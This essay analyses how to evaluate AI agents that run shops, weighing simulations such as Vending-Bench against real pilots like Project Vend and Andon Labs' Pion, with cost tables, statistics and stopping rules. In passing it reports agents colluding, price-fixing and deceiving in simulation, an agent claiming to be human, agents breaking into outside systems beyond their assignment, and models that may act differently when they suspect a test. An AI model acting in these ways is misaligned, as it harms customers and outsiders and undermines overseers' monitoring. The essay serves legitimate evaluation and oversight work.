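In a real shop, a model can't excuse refusing a refund on the grounds that no one is harmed, because the refusal costs an actual person money. The model may still suspect that it is being tested. Claudius worked out in phase one that it was using Slack when its instructions said email, and a request for $50,000 of credit at a snack cabinet is odd. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that it might move to places where fewer people try to trick the models if they became aware of their unusual situation. A newer model that had read about Project Vend in training could correctly conclude that its shop was an experiment but wrongly conclude that its customers were invented, a mistake that would cost real people money.

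Asking an agent whether it is in a simulation is of limited use, because it can confidently give a false answer. During his talk, Petersson ran a copy of the San Francisco store's agent in a simulation and asked whether it thought it was in one. It answered that it was running "a very real store". Petersson reasonably took this as a sign that the copy was convincing.

The agent's behavior would be better evidence. The experimenters could send an agent the same 200 refund requests under three conditions: telling it that the customers are simulated, telling it that they are real, or telling it nothing. Suppose it refuses 30% of the requests in the first condition, 5% in the second and 20% in the third. If it believes what it is told, then it treats about 60% of the requests as simulated when told nothing, because 20% is three-fifths of the way from 5% to 30%.

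### Does the simulation pick the right shopkeeper?

A company choosing a model needs to know whether the model that does best in the simulation would also do best in a real shop. Psychologists call this predictive validity, and it matters more to the company than realism. A hiring test has predictive validity if people with high scores later do the job well, even if the test barely resembles the job.

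To measure it, researchers would rank several models in the simulation, have each model run comparable real shops, rank them again by profit and compare the two lists. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the lists match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the simulation and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the shops. Four of them move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Even a ρ this high would occur by chance about one time in 15, because 8 of the 120 possible orders of five models agree with the simulation at least that well.

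Noise in either ranking lowers the correlation between them. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. The expected correlation between two sets of scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the simulation's reliability is 0.9 and a single shop's is 0.5, even a simulation that captured the same lasting differences as the shop would show a correlation of only about 0.67. The researchers would need about 15 models, each with its own shop, for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that size at the usual 5% level.

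Anthropic called the first shop a "logical next step" for seeing how the simulated research carried over to the physical world. But neither of its two reports compares rankings of this kind, nor does Andon Labs' safety report or Petersson's talk. The February 2025 table of scores doesn't include Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was running the shop the following month. Shi and colleagues checked their simulated customers against real sales but didn't put their agents in charge of real machines.

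We can't compare models retrospectively using results from the existing shops. Project Vend's tools and sites changed along with its models, and Andon Labs published only the combined sales of its seven machines. Andon Labs' later businesses are a store and a café, which sell different products, so we can't rank the models that run them by their sales.

The simulation and the real shop agree loosely in one respect. Newer models have mostly done better in the simulation, and Claudius's shop also improved as its models changed. But one might have predicted the shop's results just as well from the models' release dates as from the simulation.

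Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 could show whether simulation scores predict a real shop's results better than release dates do. Opus 4.8 is newer but did much worse in the simulation, so badly that Andon Labs first suspected a fault in its test. Petersson connects the drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. If Andon Labs gave the two models matched sets of office shops and 4.7 won, the simulation scores would have predicted the winner correctly and the release dates would not. If 4.8 won, perhaps because customers preferred a more honest shopkeeper, companies should stop choosing models to run shops by their simulated bank balance. A single pair of models couldn't settle the question, but this pair would be far more informative than one in which the newer model also scored higher.

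### Building a simulation from a shop's records

The two methods can complement each other, since a real shop's records can supply numbers that a simulation's designer would otherwise guess. Shi and colleagues started with six months of orders from 99 vending machines, covering 220,128 items. From these they estimated how busy each machine was, how purchases at each kind of site were divided between drinks and snacks, and how popular each product was, based on its sales while it was on offer. They then rebuilt the model using only the earlier records and used it to simulate eight later weeks at 67 machines.

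The simulation's total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure, but its predictions for individual machines were much less accurate. The errors for each machine in each week added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the average of the previous four weeks. That is a useful improvement, but an agent stocking a single machine would still face many changes in demand that the simulation did not predict.

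The researchers ran this check at standard prices and did not validate how customers respond to a price change. They chose the price elasticities themselves, between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the site. In the simplest case, with one product and a constant elasticity E, the most profitable price is the cost multiplied by E / (E − 1). A can that costs the shop $1 should sell for $1.71 if E is 2.4, but for $1.40 if E is 3.5. An agent's pricing could therefore look good or bad depending on an elasticity that nobody had measured.

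The café's agent made a related mistake. Petersson reports that when Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours, it analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were best because it had sold nothing outside them, although the café had never been open at other times. A simulation built from the café's records would repeat the mistake by showing no customers outside those hours.

The remedy is to vary prices and hours on purpose while the real shop is running. An office shop could toss a coin each week to decide whether cola costs $2.00 or $2.50. If it ran a café, it could open it an hour later on randomly chosen days. The records would then contain some evidence about prices and hours that the agent would never have tried itself. This would be easier in an office than in most businesses because the staff already expect the shop to behave strangely.

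Andon Labs has also begun to copy whole businesses. In each copy, the agent keeps its real history up to a chosen moment, and everything afterwards is simulated. Petersson says this greatly reduces the signs that a model suspects it is in a simulation, at least for the first few exchanges.

Andon Labs' first published example comes from one of its AI-run radio stations, where a listener requested a song closely associated with Nazi marches and Gemini played it. The company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. In some of its reasoning, Gemini mentioned the song's history and the need for care, then played the song anyway.

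With only 25 trials per model, these rates are rough. A model that would play the song one time in ten has about a 7% chance of refusing 25 times in a row. The other models also presumably started with a history that Gemini had written, and the choices in a station's history might influence what its next operator treats as normal.

For a shop, a copy of this kind would be better for studying a single decision, such as whether to grant a refund or sign a contract for onions, than for studying a whole season. After the copy is made, the software supplies every new customer, so with each simulated week the real history makes up less of what the agent reads.

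Records from several months could at least show where the simulated customers go wrong. The designers could build them from the first four months of a shop's log, simulate the next four and compare the results with what happened. They should compare total sales and how often people haggle, complain and come back. If the simulated customers still ask for free crisps in month eight, when the real ones are asking for cheap gold bars, the designers will know which assumption to change.

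## When a pilot is worth its cost

Somebody has to run a real shop before designers can build a simulation from its records. But a real shop costs money, takes up staff time and exposes people to an agent that may misbehave. A company that already has a decent simulation therefore has to decide whether a pilot would teach it enough to justify the money, time and risk.

### A budget for 12 weeks

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published the full cost of an office pilot. The table gives an invented budget for one agent-run cabinet over 12 weeks, with restocking at $25 an hour and engineering at $100 an hour.

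| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions and connecting tools | 55 engineer hours | $5,500 |
| Cabinet, fridge, checkout screen and camera | Bought new | $3,000 |
| Stock that people steal, waste or get for free | Guess | $2,000 |
| Ordering, unpacking and restocking | 5 hours a week | $1,500 |
| Model fees | $500 a week | $6,000 |
| Reading logs and approving actions | 10 engineer hours a week | $12,000 |
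| Total | | $30,000 |

Lost stock is one of the smallest costs of a pilot, although stories about these shops focus on free snacks and games consoles. Even the newsroom that set out to ruin its agent put it only about $1,000 in the red. Monitoring is the largest cost and the worst one to cut, because a pilot that nobody watches yields little information beyond a bank balance.

Waiting for cheaper models would not save much either. The effective price firms pay for tokens fell by 41% between March and September 2026, according to figures from the spending-management company Ramp (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). A fall of that size would cut this budget by about $2,500, or 8%.

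The table also leaves out the effect of slow results, which may arrive after a newer model does. How much this matters depends on the finding. In its launch post for Pion, its platform for AI-run businesses, Andon Labs expects blunders to disappear as models get smarter and cunning behaviour to get worse (the post is available in French as *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*). The company counts the email to the FBI as a blunder, and price-fixing between rival agents as cunning. If it is right, a pilot that spends three months counting blunders produces figures that soon go out of date. But Andon Labs found most of the cunning behaviour in a simulation, so its distinction is a weak argument for running a real shop.

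### People who did not agree to take part

Some of the risk falls on suppliers, job applicants and strangers with an email address, none of whom agreed to a test. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during security evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had attacked targets outside its assignment, though those targets were simulated.

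Those agents were doing security work, so we can't use the incidents to estimate how often a shopkeeping agent would do something similar. But they show that experienced testers can be wrong about what an agent will do and what it can reach. A shop pilot should therefore have limits that hold even if the agent ignores its instructions, and ordinary software or a bank can enforce most of them.

- **Spending.** A prepaid card with a weekly limit is safer than an instruction to be careful. The limit should cover the total as well as each purchase, because ten orders of $80 come to $800.
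- **Mail.** The agent can write freely to addresses that a person has approved, but a person reads the first message to anyone new. A daily maximum protects outsiders if the agent panics and starts writing to everybody.
- **Contracts.** The agent cannot accept terms, sign anything or promise future delivery above a small value without a person's approval.

The limit on contracts is necessary because a spending limit doesn't stop the agent from making promises. The agent could cancel its $1 happy-hour orders because the customers probably didn't take them seriously, but a stranger with a written promise might sue.

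Andon Labs planned in August 2025 to keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation. That is a good policy to adopt voluntarily, but operators have an incentive not to. They get the data and publicity from a pilot, while outsiders bear part of the harm. An operator that ignores the harm to outsiders will run too many pilots and supervise them too lightly.

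### Would the result change a decision?

A pilot is worth running when the expected benefit of improving a decision exceeds the pilot's extra cost over more simulation. Economists call this expected benefit the value of information. If a company has already signed a contract to put agents in all its offices, a pilot can't change that decision, so it has no value for that decision.

Suppose a company with 40 offices is considering opening an agent-run shop in each. If the agent is sound, each shop will be worth $5,000 to the company over its first year. If the agent has a serious fault that the simulation missed, each shop will cost $7,500 in refunds, staff time and removal. The company estimates a 30% chance of such a fault. Opening all 40 shops at once has an expected value of 0.7 × $200,000 − 0.3 × $300,000, or $50,000, so with no further evidence the company should go ahead.

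It could instead run the $30,000 pilot first and cancel the plan if a serious fault turns up. Suppose the pilot would reveal a serious fault 80% of the time and wrongly fail a sound agent 10% of the time. The chance that the agent is sound and passes is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The chance that it is faulty and passes is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. The expected value is then 0.63 × $200,000 − 0.06 × $300,000, or $108,000. Suppose another $5,000 of simulation would also help, but would reveal only 40% of such faults, with the same rate of false alarms.

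| Choice | Expected value before cost | Cost | Expected value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open all the shops now | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Simulate more, then decide | $72,000 | $5,000 | $67,000 |
| Run the pilot, then decide | $108,000 | $30,000 | $78,000 |

The pilot is worth $36,000 more than further simulation and costs $25,000 more, so the company should run it. With only 20 offices, the gains and losses would halve. The pilot would then be worth only $18,000 more but still cost $25,000 more, so the company should simulate instead. The pilot is worth its extra cost only if there are at least 28 offices.

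Delay can also change which option is better. If the company cares only about the next 52 weeks and the pilot takes 12 of them, the $108,000 falls to about $83,000. Further simulation is then the better choice even with 40 offices, if it takes only a few days.

The 80% and the 40% are the weakest numbers in this example because nobody has measured how many serious faults either method finds. Andon Labs could do so by listing the faults that have appeared in its real shops and checking how many had already appeared in its simulations.

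The rule is harder to apply to a research company, whose findings may change other people's decisions. Andon Labs writes in its launch post that it wants the public, researchers and policymakers to know how far AI systems can acquire resources by running businesses. That aim is reasonable but hard to value in dollars. The post's best example of a finding that changed a decision came from a simulation. After agents in Vending-Bench Arena began to collude and deceive, Anthropic changed how it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and deception fell considerably. A sponsor that wants to justify a real shop on similar grounds should at least name the decision it hopes to influence and who would make it.

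### Failures that a short pilot will miss

Some faults are so rare that a pilot will probably end before they occur. If a failure has probability p in each interaction, the chance that one interaction goes well is 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that happens once in 1,000 interactions has a 39% chance of appearing in 500 interactions and a 95% chance of appearing in 3,000. A shop with 20 interactions a day would need 25 working days to reach 500 and 150 working days, or 30 weeks, to reach 3,000. At that pace, a single office may not reach 3,000 interactions before its model is out of date.

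The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a pilot with no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So 500 interactions without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, or one in 167. If the rate were higher, a clean run of 500 would happen less than 5% of the time. This is a much weaker claim than "the agent doesn't do this", which is how people tend to read a clean record.

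Andon Labs reported, for example, that it had seen no agent try to collect sensitive information from customers. If its 500 users were independent observations, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who face such an attempt would be about 0.6%. But users of the same machine were not independent, so the seven machines arguably provide only seven observations. With so few, 3/n is too rough, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/7), gives an upper bound of 35% of machines.

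Events are also not independent over time. Claudius's claims to be human, for example, came in a cluster. If an agent goes through such an episode in one week out of 20, a 30-week pilot has a 79% chance of including one, whether the shop handles 100 messages a week or 10,000. Running the pilot for more weeks or in more separate shops would raise that chance.

Finally, the formula counts only failures that somebody notices. If reviewers catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also doesn't apply to a determined attacker, who looks for the one message in 1,000 that works and then sends it every day.

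### From simulation to shop and back

Given these figures, alternating between simulation and real trade seems sensible. Simulation should come first, to compare models and fix known faults. Vending-Bench showed in 2025 that an agent can try to sell goods before they arrive, so it would be wasteful to pay people to restock a fridge just to find that out again.

A short, closely supervised pilot should come next, to find faults that nobody had thought of. One Andon Labs agent created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. In the MacBook incident, people copied an employee's Slack profile to fool an agent. Andon Labs admitted that it could easily have prevented this with more foresight, but said that finding every security flaw before deployment is difficult. At Andon Market, Luna makes a mistake that a designer would be unlikely to include in a simulation.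 The agent keeps noticing a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor, takes it for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to pick it up, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted on Slashdot.

About 500 interactions would be enough for this stage. A fault that occurs once in 100 interactions would have a better than 99% chance of appearing at least once. The pilot will miss many rarer faults, and even 1,000 interactions would leave a 37% chance of missing one that occurs once in 1,000.

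The experimenters should then return to simulation to measure how often each new fault occurs. Andon Labs did something similar after Luna was slow to dismiss the late worker. It replayed the situation with seven leading models, according to News Anyway. A replay takes minutes, while the original episode took months and involved a real person's job.

Combining the two methods can also help estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the pilot. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an undelivered order once in 200 interactions, and the agent wrongly refuses one such request in five. The failure then occurs once in 1,000 interactions and would probably not appear in a 500-interaction pilot. But the pilot has a 92% chance of including at least one such request. The experimenters can replay that request hundreds of times to estimate how often the agent wrongly refuses it, then multiply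 that rate by the frequency of such requests in the pilot. The estimate will still be rough, because 500 interactions contain only two or three of these requests on average and real customers word them differently.

A larger trial makes sense only for testing a claim about business results, such as that agents raise profit. Under the earlier assumptions about how much profit varies, it would need about 35 agent-run shops and as many comparison shops. At $24,500 each, the invented budget minus setup work, the agent-run shops alone would cost more than $850,000. A vending chain with thousands of machines might gain enough from the answer to pay for the trial, but a company with 40 offices would not, nor would one that only wants to know whether the agent can be tricked.

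Some useful comparisons cost much less. Anthropic has also let Claude trade on behalf of 69 employees in a marketplace for their belongings. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* reports that the agents completed 186 deals for about $4,000 of goods. Anthropic ran four versions in parallel and found a marked gap in performance, which the participants could not detect. It is hard to run four versions of an office shop at once, but it is often possible with a pilot of a single task, such as negotiating a price.

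### When to stop

Experimenters should write the stopping rules before the shop opens, because a pilot that has become entertaining or famous is hard to close. These would cover most cases:

- **Harm to outsiders.** Stop at once if the agent gets around a limit on spending, mail or contracts, or enters a system that it has no permission to use. Restart only after somebody has found the cause.
- **Money.** Stop when losses reach a fixed sum, counting promises to customers as well as cash.
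- **Unread logs.** Pause the agent if the reviewers fall more than a day behind.
- **No more surprises.** Stop after 300 interactions in a row without a new kind of fault. By the 3/n rule, the chance that the next interaction brings one is then probably below about 1%.
- **A settled decision.** Stop when no plausible result from the remaining weeks would change what the company does.
- **A replaced model.** Stop, or start a new pilot with fresh records, when the company would no longer use the model on trial.

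Under the rule about surprises, the first shop might have closed after about six months, when it was becoming, as Petersson told Fortune, a bit boring. A business whose shop has become boring has good reason to keep it running but end the experiment. Anthropic could still study how staff behaved around a familiar AI shopkeeper, but that was a new question and needed its own plan.

Experimenters should not stop a pilot because profit looks good one week. Suppose an agent is exactly as profitable as the shopkeeper it replaced, and the experimenters test for a difference every week at the usual 5% level and stop as soon as they find one. Over 12 weeks, they have roughly a one in five chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. They should fix the length of a profit comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold for the early tests.

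### Pion and the prospect of many shops

Andon Labs used Pion for its own businesses for more than a year before opening the platform to others in September 2026. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, a user sets the general direction, and a supervising agent called Andonos keeps the other agents on course and sends the user updates. Users can step in at any level but don't have to. The company says it wants to allow "many more real-world experiments across many more domains" than it could run itself, as quoted by Slashdot.

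Researchers could use pooled records from such a platform to answer questions that they couldn't answer with one shop's records. If 200 businesses each logged 3,000 interactions, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 interactions would have a better than 99% chance of appearing in the combined 600,000. Because each business has its own customers and notes, these interactions would also be closer to independent observations than 600,000 messages from one office. They wouldn't be fully independent, since the businesses would still share Pion's tools and often a model.

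However, the users will not be a representative sample of businesses. People who join a waiting list for an AI-run company are likely to be enthusiastic and good with software, and to choose a business they expect an agent to handle. Andon Labs offers some teams grants to test the platform. The grants may bring in people who could not otherwise afford it, but they also let Andon Labs choose whom to encourage.

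Users will also choose when to leave, which can improve the platform's average results even if no agent gets better at its job. Suppose 100 businesses join, of which half lose $500 a month and half make $100, for an average loss of $200. If 80% of the losing businesses and 10% of the profitable ones quit within three months, 10 losing and 45 profitable businesses remain, with an average loss of about $9 a month.

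Users' help can also hide how well an agent runs a business by itself. A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". A Pion user who corrects the agent every evening may report the same profit as one who ignores it for a month, and only a careful log would show the difference. User reports can't replace that log, because people often don't notice what an agent has cost them, as Anthropic's marketplace showed. A user who relies on Andonos for news also depends on one agent's account of the others.

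Andon Labs could reduce these biases by counting every business that starts, including those that quit, and by randomly assigning models among users who agree to it. Better still, if more established businesses apply than the company can admit, it could choose the first group by lottery and compare their profits with those of the applicants still on the waiting list. Both groups would be equally keen on AI, so enthusiasm could not explain a difference. The result would apply to businesses that want an agent, which are probably the ones that most need to know.

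Monitoring may limit the platform before statistics do. Y Combinator lists Andon Labs as having a team of ten. If 200 businesses each exchanged 100 messages a day with customers, and a person needed ten seconds to read each one, the reading alone would take seven people working full time. At that scale, the company would have to make automated monitoring its top priority, which it already calls it in the launch post.

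More businesses also mean more chances to hurt somebody. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per week of seriously harming an outsider, a single shop would probably run for years without an incident, while 200 businesses would cause about ten a year. Pooled data would reveal the problem quickly, but only after several people had been harmed. Andon Labs would do better to admit businesses in small batches, all with the same limits on spending, mail and contracts, and to admit each new batch only after people have reviewed the incidents from the last.
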